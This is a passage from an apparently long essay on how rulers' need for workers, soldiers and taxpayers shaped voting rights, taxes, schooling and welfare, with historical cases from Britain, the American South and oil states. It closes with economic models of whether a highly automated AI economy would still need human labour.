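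The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. Governments mostly built extra track for reasons other than an expected war, so the track is unlikely to be just a sign that they wanted a bigger army. Onorato and colleagues cannot say the same about missiles, and because nuclear weapons arrived in the same period, the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Most men in Europe gained the vote in the period of mass armies, and some reforms look like explicit exchanges of votes for military service. Swedish reformers campaigned for "one man, one vote, one gun" after the country introduced general conscription in 1901. Britain's reform of 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and lowered the age to 19 for men who had served in the war, but took the vote away from conscientious objectors for five years. It gave women the vote only if they were over 30, which excluded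 most of the young women who had made shells for the war.

France bargained over political rights with only some of its African soldiers. Residents of four old colonial towns in Senegal already had an elected deputy in Paris, Blaise Diagne. In 1916 he secured their French citizenship in connection with their military service. Men from the rest of French West Africa fought in the same war as colonial subjects and returned without the vote. France needed soldiers from both groups, but only the townsmen had a deputy who could demand rights in return for their service.

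The effect of war on taxes is easier to measure. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage (2010) argue that when governments conscripted the poor, people demanded that the rich make a comparable sacrifice. New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation* quotes figures from their later book. The average top rate of income tax rose from 4% in 1913 to 63% in 1920 in countries that mobilised for the First World War, and from 10% to 17% in countries that did not. Part of this gap may reflect how much money the fighting countries needed.

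Needing soldiers gave elites a reason to compromise, but they could sometimes resist. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

The need for soldiers seems to explain wartime taxes better than it explains voting rights. The number of democracies more than doubled between the early 1970s and 2000, even as armies shrank. If democracy had depended on mass armies, it should have retreated. The collapse of the Soviet Union and pressure from abroad explain some of this growth, and habits of voting may outlast the conditions that produced them. Top tax rates, by contrast, fell in most rich countries, as we would expect from Scheve and Stasavage's argument.

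### Schools for skills or obedience

Elites also paid for ordinary people's children to go to school. In a 2006 paper, the economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav argued that industrialists did this out of self-interest. As machines grew more complicated, factory owners profited from workers who could read instructions and do arithmetic, but no single owner wanted to pay for schooling that would benefit his competitors. Owners therefore supported tax-funded public schools. As evidence, Galor and Moav showed that members of Parliament from areas with more skill-intensive industry were more likely to support England's Education Act of 1902.

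That vote took place more than thirty years after England began building a national system of elementary schools. Elsewhere, the timing is even harder to explain by employers' needs. Frederick the Great ordered Prussian children to attend school in 1763, when most of them would grow up to work on farms.

The political scientist Agustina Paglayan has argued that states built primary schools mostly to make people obedient. Using data on Europe and Latin America, she found that primary schooling expanded faster after civil wars. After a civil war in 1859, Chile's government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. In a 2021 study of 109 countries over two centuries, she found that state-controlled primary schooling began, on average, almost a century before democracy. In three-quarters of countries, most children already had access to it when democracy arrived.

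Paglayan's findings suggest that primary schooling was less a concession to workers than a way of managing them. Rulers still depended on their subjects, since those who wanted obedience usually also wanted recruits and taxpayers. According to a paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), European elites tried to give their populations a common identity and offered more public services so that people would agree to fight in mass armies.

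Galor and Moav's account may better explain later and more advanced schooling, though voters may also have mattered there. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues find that democracy is associated with more secondary schooling, but that its effects on inequality are ambiguous. Elites who wanted only simple work could have an interest in restricting education. After Nat Turner's slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, several southern states tightened their bans on teaching slaves to read.

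### Taxes, oil and diamonds

Medieval kings summoned parliaments largely because they needed consent to new taxes. This gave influence to people with enough property to make their refusal matter. Ordinary people paid too, but rarely got anything in return. Eighteenth-century Britain raised most of its revenue from duties on goods such as beer, salt and soap, and a labourer could avoid these taxes only by going without the goods.

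Rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil, are rare examples of governments that depend much less on their people. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested this was because a government with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large security force, and because its people are less likely to move into jobs in which they would organise.

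Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that this comparison might confuse the effect of oil with the effects of other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia was not a democracy before it had oil, so the fact that it is less democratic than Denmark is little evidence that oil is the cause. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on natural resources. In some of their tests, greater reliance had a positive effect on democracy.

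Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo had mixed two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. Using the same data, Ross and Andersen found that oil made it harder for countries to become democratic after about 1980, but not before. This is what one would expect if oil hinders democracy by giving rulers money. However, they proposed the dividing line after seeing results that did not fit.

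Anar Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy worldwide that was too large to dismiss. The link remained after allowing for journals' preference for striking results, but it varied considerably between regions and depended on countries' institutions.

Norway and Botswana show how much democratic institutions can matter when they predate resource wealth. Norwegian men had been voting for seven decades, and women for more than five, when oil companies found a major field in 1969. The state still taxes wages heavily and puts its oil revenue into a fund that elected politicians oversee. Botswana became independent in 1966, found diamonds a year later, and has held regular elections ever since, although the same party won all of them until 2024. Resource income seems to help rulers resist demands for democracy more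 than it helps them abolish a democracy that already works.

In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), Jill Crystal describes how Kuwait's rulers once relied on wealthy merchants for revenue and had to consult them. When oil money arrived, the rulers no longer needed the merchants' taxes, and the merchants largely gave up their political role in return for a share of the oil wealth. Kuwait kept an elected parliament that was unusually strong for the Gulf, but the emir suspended it in 2024.

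Elsewhere in the Gulf, people's rights hardly depend on how much the economy needs their work. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do an even larger share of the private sector's work. Both economies would stop without them. Yet they cannot vote or form independent unions, and the government can deport strikers and recruit replacements abroad. Citizens are much less important as workers, but they receive secure public jobs, free schooling and health care, and help with housing, though they too have little say in government.

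The generosity to citizens suggests that people can receive a lot from a state that hardly needs their work. Part of the reason may be that rulers fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on its citizens. Bahrain, which has much less oil, relied more on force. Its police included many men recruited from abroad, who had fewer ties to the protesters, and Saudi troops came to help the government.

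### Needed for generations without rights

No study compares how much all these causes contributed to the growth of political rights, and the existing estimates measure different things. Revolt and war are better supported than the everyday need for labour as explanations of when elites gave way. Workers were needed just as much in the years before a reform as in the year it passed. By then, a war, a crisis or a new organisation had usually made people more dangerous or divided the elite. Rivalry within the elite and peaceful campaigning explain much of the reform of 1832, and probably less of the reforms that followed the First World War.

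Rulers' need for people's cooperation may still have been necessary for political rights, since an elite that could replace its workers and soldiers would have had less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. Evidence from oil states gives some support to this idea. But the need was never enough by itself. Russia's rulers relied on peasants for food, taxes and soldiers for centuries before peasants first voted for a national parliament in 1906, after a lost war, a general strike and revolts across the countryside. South Africa's gold mines could not have run without black miners, who had no vote in national elections until 1994. Every society has needed women's work, but Switzerland did not let women vote in national elections until 1971.

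In some cases, elites opposed rights because they needed the workers. Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War and lost it around 1900, when white landowners still depended on black families to grow their cotton. The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that these landowners also had their allies in Congress keep federal welfare away from farm workers, because people with another source of support would have been harder to control. By the time Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, machines picked most of the cotton. Alston and Ferrie think mechanisation made landowners less determined to block welfare, since they now had more to gain if workers left than if they stayed.

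## What happened to groups whose labour was no longer needed

By the 1960s, many landowners in the American South wanted black families to leave, after decades of trying to keep them in the cotton fields. Over the previous two centuries, British employers and landlords had also stopped needing several large groups of workers and tenants. Some of these British workers and tenants received poor relief, while others received eviction notices.

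### Spinners and weavers

Before factories, women all over Britain spun wool, flax and cotton into yarn at home. It could take ten spinners to supply one weaver, according to the economic historian Joyce Burnette. Schneider estimates in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the population, worked as spinners in 1770, nearly all of them women and children. They earned little, but they could fit the work around the harvest, and in winter there was often no other paid work.

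Spinning machines replaced women who spun by hand within about two generations. Schneider compared the writer Arthur Young's surveys from around 1770 with replies from the same places to a government inquiry into poor relief in 1834. In Young's time, women were short of work in only one of these places. By 1834, none reported any spinning, and half had little or only irregular work for women. Of all 1,563 parishes that replied to the inquiry, 14% had no work for women at all. The replies can't be used to calculate an unemployment rate. Farm work for women was also declining, but several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

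Few hand spinners could follow the work into the factories. Humphries and Schneider estimate that factories in the 1790s paid about twice what hand spinners had typically earned, but the mills were few and far from most spinners' homes. The mills also had little work for men, so a farm labourer's family could not easily move to one. A pamphlet of about 1794, *Observations . . . on the Loss of Woollen Spinning*, pointed out that the men who combed wool might find another trade, while labourers' wives and daughters had no other work to turn to.

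Spinners had no vote and no unions. Parliament investigated their distress in Lancashire in 1780 but did nothing about the machines. A booklet from the same year proposed taxing the machines, but nobody acted on it. Parishes had a legal duty to support their poor, and in Berkshire, magistrates granted allowances to replace lost income from spinning. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, argues that this relief prevented unrest and so made the machines easier to introduce. Local property owners paid for the relief through their taxes, and in 1834 Parliament responded to the rising cost by making it much harsher.

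Handloom weavers, most of whom were men, prospered for a time thanks to cheap machine-made yarn. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), Allen argues that their high pay then led to their replacement. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1803, sent the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver averaged 65. Manufacturers could still profit from it because hand weavers were so expensive and factories could run it for longer hours with lower-paid women. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, a power loom would have needed to make about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing, and inventors might have given up before reaching that speed.

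If Allen is right, workers who become scarce enough to bargain for high pay also increase the reward for finding a substitute for them. He makes the same argument about hand spinners, but the evidence there is weaker. Humphries and Schneider found no rise in spinners' wages that would have encouraged anyone to invent a machine.

After their pay collapsed, handloom weavers could have earned more in a factory. Acemoglu and Johnson report that by 1820 handloom weavers made 99 pence a week, while cotton factory workers made about 120. But factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs, and 240,000 people still wove by hand. The trade shrank slowly as weavers died or left and their children found other work, and by 1850 only about 40,000 cotton handloom weavers remained.

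Weavers were better organised than spinners, but few could vote. The House of Commons rejected a minimum wage for them in 1808. In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people, many of them weavers, who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. More than a dozen people died. A royal commission on the weavers concluded in 1841 that little could be done except to warn them to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

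### Threshing machines

Farm labourers in southern England were more successful at obstructing the machines. Threshing, or beating grain out of its husks, had provided up to half of their winter income. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) reports that a horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. Winter unemployment was 7.6% where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere.

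Caprettini and Voth used newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. During the Swing riots of 1830–32, there was unrest in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without. To test whether the machines helped cause the unrest, they compared parishes with different soils. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and English farmers mostly grew it on lighter soils. Parishes with lighter soils had more machines and more Swing riots, but no more unrest before 1830.

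The soil method suggests that each machine led to about 6.5 extra riots, while a simpler comparison suggests fewer than 0.4. Caprettini and Voth think the simpler figure is too low, partly because they could not find most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. The evidence that machines caused riots is fairly convincing, but the number of riots per machine is very uncertain.

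Labourers who could find other work rioted less. The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in those farther away. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land.

The government punished the rioters severely, but in *Captain Swing* (1969), Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the labourers had been unusually effective machine-breakers, because threshing machines did not return on the old scale for years. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines*, also reported that new technology spread more slowly for decades in areas that had rioted, but the published article does not include this claim. Even so, people whose work has lost its value can sometimes make replacing them expensive, especially when the machines are kept in barns that are easy to burn.

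Farmers also still needed these labourers at harvest. The economic historian George Boyer has argued that this is why farmers, who controlled much of the parish relief, had been willing to support idle men through the winter. If the men had left for the towns, farmers would have been short of workers to bring in the wheat.

### Highland tenants and sheep

In the Scottish Highlands, landlords replaced tenants with sheep. Devine (1987) describes the Highland Clearances as the eviction and displacement of people from entire districts between about 1760 and 1860. Clan chiefs had once valued tenants as fighting men as well as for their rent. In 1746 the government defeated a rebellion in which several clans had fought. It then broke the chiefs' military power, so they no longer needed fighting men. Sheep farmers offered much higher rents than the tenants could pay and needed only a few shepherds.

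The best-known evictions took place on the Sutherland estate, where they peaked between 1814 and 1820, according to the National Library of Scotland's *1814-20*. The estate moved thousands of people from inland valleys to small plots on the coast, where its managers expected them to take up fishing. Patrick Sellar, who directed some of the evictions, stood trial for culpable homicide in 1816, and the jury acquitted him.

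During the wars with France, tens of thousands of people on the west coast and islands of the Scottish Highlands gathered and burned seaweed to make kelp, an ash used in soap and glass. Landlords gave them plots too small to live on, so that they had to do this work. When many wanted to emigrate, landlords supported an 1803 law that raised the price of the voyage to America, officially to protect passengers' health. After the wars, cheaper foreign products returned and the price of kelp collapsed. By the middle of the nineteenth century, landlords were paying for tenants' passage to Canada and Australia, and some forced them onto the ships.

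This is unusually direct evidence that the need for labour can determine whether an elite holds people in place or drives them out, because the landlords and the communities were largely the same in both cases. When the potato crop failed in 1846, however, charities, the government and many landlords supplied food, and far fewer people died than in Ireland. The landlords wanted the land, and most did not much care where the people went. It is therefore badly wrong to compare the Clearances to the Holocaust, as some writers have done according to the London Review of Books' *The Scottish Clearances*, a review of a later book by Devine.

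Tenants had no vote and almost no legal right to stay. Richards disputes historians' long-held view that they accepted this passively. In the early 1880s, tenants of these small plots, called crofters, withheld rent and occupied land on Skye. Many gained the vote in 1884 and helped elect several sympathetic members of Parliament the next year. In 1886 Parliament protected crofters from eviction and set up a commission to fix fair rents, though the law did nothing for the families who had already gone. Landlords needed the crofters' work no more than they had thirty years earlier, but the crofters now had votes and public sympathy.

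### Cotton planters and federal welfare

The American South is the most detailed case of an elite that changed its politics when it stopped needing workers. After slavery, poor families grew most southern cotton on plots they worked for a share of the crop or for wages. Cotton needed many workers for weeding in early summer and picking in autumn, so planters wanted families who would stay all year and work hard without close supervision.

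Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, argue that planters secured loyal workers through an unwritten bargain. In return, a planter might lend a family money, pay its doctor, help its older members or speak to the sheriff when a son was in trouble. Protection was especially valuable to black families because they could not vote or count on the courts or the police to defend them. Planters belonged to the class that kept black families in this position, so in effect they rewarded loyalty with protection from a danger they helped to maintain.

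Planters' allies in Congress could keep federal welfare from undercutting this bargain because they rarely faced serious opponents, stayed in office for decades and chaired powerful committees. The Social Security Act of 1935 left out farm workers and domestic servants, although some historians think the main reason was that contributions from them were hard to collect. In 1943 southerners helped cut back the Farm Security Administration, a federal agency that lent money to poor tenants and sought better contracts for them.

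Machines picked about half of the American cotton crop in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970. Planters needed a few tractor drivers instead of dozens of families. According to Alston and Ferrie, planters could leave taxpayers elsewhere to support the people they no longer employed, and much of the new welfare spending went to northern cities, which gave those people a reason to move there. In 1964, congressional committees dominated by southerners let through the Food Stamp Act and the Economic Opportunity Act, a central part of President Johnson's War on Poverty.

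In a review for the Independent Institute, the historian J. Morgan Kousser objects that Congress had already extended Social Security to farm workers in three steps between 1950 and 1956, before most planters used mechanical pickers. He adds that nobody knows how many planters offered paternalistic benefits or how generous they were. Collins, in a review, recommends Alston and Ferrie's later book, *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State*, but agrees that paternalism is hard to measure. Perhaps planters just wanted to keep wages low. That would undermine the account of paternalism, but such planters would also have had less reason to oppose welfare once they needed little labour.

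Another difficulty is that mechanisation was partly a response to workers leaving. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies the Mississippi flood of 1927, when the river broke through its levees in 145 places. The Red Cross set up refugee camps and put local authorities, in effect the planters, in charge of them. Black refugees had to work on levees or farms, often just to get food, and guards beat people who tried to leave. Planters could apply to have their workers sent back. Many families still left for Chicago and other northern cities.

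Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded counties with similar counties in the same state that had stayed dry. The flooded counties lost black population at once and did not regain it. Over the following decades, their landowners used more machinery and ran larger farms. Unflooded counties near other large southern rivers showed little such change, so being near a river does not explain the result. Land values in the flooded counties did not rise, which suggests that landowners were no better off with machines than they had been with cheap labour. This helps explain why they had tried so hard to keep their workers.

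The same thing happened on a larger scale after the Second World War. *Lay Down the Shovel and Hoe* (Jerome, 2020) describes how planters in the Mississippi Delta organised to promote mechanisation because so many black workers had left that labour had become expensive. As with the handloom weavers, scarcity gave workers some power and employers a reason to do without them. The consequences of mechanisation fell mainly on the workers who had stayed rather than those who had left for Chicago.

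In the winter of 1962–63, officials in Leflore County, Mississippi, stopped distributing the federal surplus food that more than 20,000 people relied on, in retaliation for a campaign to register black voters. When farm workers in the Delta went on strike in 1965 for $1.25 an hour, planters evicted strikers and got the work done in other ways, and the strike collapsed.

Mechanisation may explain why planters fought less hard against welfare, but not why Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which most southern members voted against. The civil rights movement succeeded largely by finding people who did depend on black Americans or who could be shamed into acting. Bus companies and shops needed black customers, and northern politicians needed the votes of black families who had left the South. Television footage of police attacking marchers persuaded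 many white Americans to support the movement even though they had nothing to gain.

The vote then helped black southerners whose labour planters no longer wanted. In Mississippi, the proportion of black adults registered to vote rose from about 7% in 1964 to nearly 60% by 1968. The economists Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington found in a 2014 study that after the Voting Rights Act ended literacy tests, state governments sent more money to counties with larger black populations. So political rights can partly replace bargaining power, although black southerners needed a great deal of outside help to get them.

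### Why people who do not work get support

Most governments also support people whose work nobody expects to need again. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions. This spending would be very hard to explain if elites and governments gave people only what their labour was worth to them.

Votes are part of the reason. The political scientist Andrea Campbell has shown that Social Security helped make older Americans unusually active in politics by giving them time, money and a benefit to defend. But most recipients of Britain's first state pensions in 1909 were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections. In 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that dictatorships spent about as much on pensions as democracies with similar incomes and populations.

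Family ties help explain the British case. A pension for an elderly widow also helped the working son who would otherwise have had to support her, and he was more likely to have a vote. Children depend even more on the influence of others, which does not always protect them. In 2021 the United States temporarily expanded its payments to parents, and child poverty fell to 5.2% under the government's Supplemental Poverty Measure. Congress let the expansion lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% the next year.

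Pensioners can also claim that they have paid for their benefits. President Franklin Roosevelt insisted on funding Social Security from workers' contributions so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." The claim has political force even when the contributions do not cover the benefits. Ida May Fuller, who received the first monthly payment in 1940, had paid in less than $25 and went on to collect almost $23,000.

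Many taxpayers support pensions because they expect to need one themselves. Governments spend money on children because they expect to need them as adults. In 1906 Parliament allowed local authorities to provide free school meals, after the army had rejected large numbers of men for the Boer War as physically unfit. Undernourished children could not do much for Britain in 1906, but they might become useful soldiers or workers by 1920.

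None of these reasons applies well to people born with severe disabilities. They may never work, most have paid no contributions, and healthy adults know that being born disabled cannot happen to them. Their support depends more than anyone else's on relatives and on the belief that people deserve care whether or not they are useful.

In 1940 and 1941 Nazi Germany gassed about 70,000 disabled and mentally ill people, having told the public how much they cost to feed. Relatives began to suspect the truth, and in August 1941 the bishop Clemens August von Galen warned in a sermon that if the state could kill unproductive people, it would next kill the old and soldiers crippled in the war. Hitler stopped the gassings three weeks later. Protest had some effect even under a dictatorship, but doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation, and many more people died.

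Galen's warning relied on people being able to imagine themselves or their parents among the victims. It was usually harder to imagine joining the groups displaced from work. Few members of Parliament expected to become hand spinners, and few white voters in Mississippi could imagine becoming black sharecroppers. *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (Martin Gilens, 1999) found that white Americans' opposition to welfare was closely linked to the belief that black people were lazy. The same Americans strongly supported spending on the elderly.

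### The workers who were still needed

In all these cases, some people's labour was no longer needed, but employers elsewhere in the economy still needed workers. Hand spinners lost their income just as weavers were earning more than ever, so some families lost one wage and gained another. Weavers' children could work in factories. Evicted Highlanders found jobs in Glasgow or on farms in Canada, and people who left the Mississippi Delta found jobs in Chicago. Moving was often miserable, and many older people never recovered what they had lost, but employers usually wanted their children's labour.

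Pensioners, disabled people and children also depend on people who work. Taxes on wages pay for much of their support, and the relatives who defend that support can vote, strike or refuse to pay taxes. These precedents cannot show how well votes, family ties or moral norms would protect people if nearly everyone's labour lost its value at once, because that has never happened.

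## Whether a highly automated economy would still need human labour

Nobody has seen a highly automated economy, so forecasts about one have to rely on current trends, historical comparisons and economic models. The lost-dependence argument requires both that automation be widespread and that elites would lose little if people stopped working.

### Automation by late 2026

AI has changed office work more than physical work. In a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, American workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. The share has probably risen since. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that in 49% of occupations, people had used its AI system Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. This means only that somebody had used it for those tasks, and most people in those occupations may still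 do them unaided.

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories at the end of 2024, or roughly one for every 750 workers worldwide.

AI's effect on employment has been small overall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs. But in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. There was no such gap for experienced workers. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

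Employers therefore seem to be hiring fewer beginners for some jobs while needing about as many workers overall as before. AI may not explain the whole gap, since employers hired unusually heavily during the pandemic in some of the exposed occupations, such as programming.

*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while lowering the labour share, though wages could fall in some sectors. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a condition for wages to rise while the labour share falls. Let σ measure how easily AI can replace workers, and let α be the share of income that goes to physical capital. More AI lowers the labour share if σ is above 1, but it still raises wages if σ is below 1/α. If α is a third, more AI has both effects when σ is between 1 and 3.

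### Comparative advantage and horses

A common reason for optimism is comparative advantage, a principle usually credited to David Ricardo. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or clean 20 rooms in an hour, while a person can write one report or clean one room. Cleaning a room takes the machine as long as writing five reports, but takes the person only as long as writing one. The machine's owner therefore gains by paying the person anything less than the value of five reports to clean a room.

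In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the podcast hosts Benzell and Fradkin describe a version of this argument in which people are to advanced AI as ants are to people. Even a far more capable AI would have better uses for some of its time, so it might find people worth trading with.

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people would earn enough to live on. If a machine costs $40 an hour to run and cleans 20 rooms in that time, each room costs $2, so nobody will pay more than $2 an hour to a person who takes an hour to clean one. If the machine's cost falls to $4 an hour, the most that person can earn falls to 20 cents. An hour's pay still buys five machine-written reports, but the price of food and rent may not have fallen as much, especially if machines and people compete for land.

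Comparative advantage guarantees only that people who trade freely do at least as well as they would without trading. This is reassuring for a family with a farm, but a person with no land or savings would have nothing without trade, so it guarantees them very little.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, which tractors had first made less important and then replaced. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark has pointed out that horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage no longer covered their feed. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter.

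The number of horses grew for decades after railways arrived, partly because horses were needed to carry goods to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could have concluded from this long record that steam power increased demand for horses.

One objection to comparing workers with horses is that people can learn new kinds of work, but that helps only if machines cannot do the new work more cheaply. A better objection is that many people own homes, pensions or shares and could live partly on those, whereas horses owned nothing. However, this concerns people's income rather than whether anyone needs their labour. People can also vote and organise, which horses could not. The horse population has also partly recovered. The United States now has more than 6 million horses, many of them kept for riding and racing, though the economy would run without them.

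### How wages could rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) model an economy in which wages rise for a long time and then fall suddenly. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into small tasks, ranked by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines gradually become able to do the harder ones. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage of one holds back the rest.

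At first, automation raises wages. Machines take over the easier tasks, workers concentrate on the others, and the economy produces more of everything. But as machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into those that remain. Eventually the remaining tasks can't employ everyone, and some workers have to do work that machines also do. Competition then pulls every wage down to what it costs to rent a machine.

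The table shows one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of machinery for each unit of labour. In tasks that both can do, a unit of machinery produces as much as a unit of labour. The last two columns extend the example to show how much output would fall if workers stopped and the machines kept running.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output lost if half the workers stop | Output lost if all stop |
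|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% | 48% | 100% |
| 87% | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43% | 39% | 100% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 19% | 100% |
| 99% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 100% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% | 5% | 9% |

The wage rises almost sevenfold, then falls by about 85% as the share of tasks that machines can do goes from 82% to 91%. Someone looking only at wages before that fall would see no sign of it coming, so two centuries of rising pay are weak evidence against a future collapse.

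The last two columns show that an economy can depend on workers while paying them little. When machines can do 99% of tasks, workers earn as little as they would under full automation, yet production would stop without them because nobody would do the last 1%. Workers would still find it hard to use this bargaining power, because the last tasks need only about a tenth of them. If the other nine-tenths went on strike, output would fall by only about 8%.

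The amount of machinery also matters. If owners build machines fast enough, labour stays scarce for longer and wages keep rising. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, and simulate four scenarios:

- In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks are always too complex for machines, and wages rise forever.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything within 20 years, and wages collapse as that point approaches.
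- In the aggressive AGI scenario, the same happens within 5 years.
- In the last scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse, then recover once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again.

Much therefore depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh's argument for a limit is that the human brain has finite computing power. They also doubt that new jobs would help, because new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people did before. The argument for a limit seems strong for work that depends only on ability, but it is weaker for work that people want done by a person, because a machine with more computing power is still not a person.

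### Wages tied to the cost of computing

Looking further ahead, Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who advises Anthropic, assumes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that AI can do all work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Some work is a bottleneck, meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless the quantity of that work keeps increasing or its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, growing food, moving goods and keeping order. Other work is supplementary, meaning growth can continue even if its quantity stays the same. Restrepo suggests that crafts, hospitality and customer support may be supplementary.

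In his model, machines end up doing at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people generated electricity, for example, the supply would stay roughly fixed while computing power grew. The price of electricity would rise until it became profitable to use computers for that work too. This is also why people and machines would not simply specialise in what each does relatively best. Similarly, when a huge economy trades with a tiny one, the huge one often makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

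If all work is a bottleneck, output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker whom it would take h units to replace earns A × h. Pay no longer depends on how rich the economy is, only on how much computing the worker saves. Workers in supplementary jobs earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate their jobs.

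The labour share is

H / (Q + H)

and approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, and that this could one day reach 10^54. By those figures, today's computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so the labour share might not collapse until there is vastly more computing power. But AI already does many tasks with far less computing than a brain seems to use, so the collapse could come much sooner than the comparison suggests.

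Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. A group of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much. This conflicts less with Korinek and Suh's model than it appears to. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing at all, and in Korinek and Suh's example the wage after the collapse is far below its peak but still no lower than it was before any automation.

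Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that the relevant starting point is today's partly automated economy, and doubt that workers would gain from further automation. Restrepo's argument also weakens if land or energy is scarce, because people in the zone without AI would have to compete for them. He replies that the total of wages and income from land would still rise, but workers who own no land might not benefit.

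The speed of the change depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, Restrepo expects total wages to rise smoothly. If it is knowing how to automate a task, a worker's pay can stay high until AI learns the last task the worker was needed for, then drop suddenly.

### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers' savings also fund some of the investment in automation, for example through pension funds, so automation that cuts wages too fast could undermine its own funding. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation would stop depending on workers' savings. They treat AI systems that do people's work as "artificial labour", which can be owned and expanded like any other capital. Breakaway happens when the savings of the owners of capital and artificial labour are enough on their own to fund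 continued automation.

Suppose national income is 100. Owners of buildings and machinery receive 35, owners of artificial labour 15, and workers 50. Both groups of owners save 30% of their income and workers save 10%, so owners save 15 in total and workers 5. If continued automation requires investment of 18 a year, owners' savings are 3 too low, and the rest must come from workers' savings. Now suppose artificial labour takes over more tasks, so that its owners receive 30 and workers receive 35. Owners then save 19.5 in total, which is enough for automation to continue without workers' savings.

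Workers still do much of the work at this point, so breakaway can come well before full automation. It can even come when automation makes the economy less productive. If total income fell to 96, while artificial labour still earned 30 and other capital kept its 35% share, owners would save about 19. For the breakaway to last, owners' savings must also keep up with the cost of automating harder tasks.

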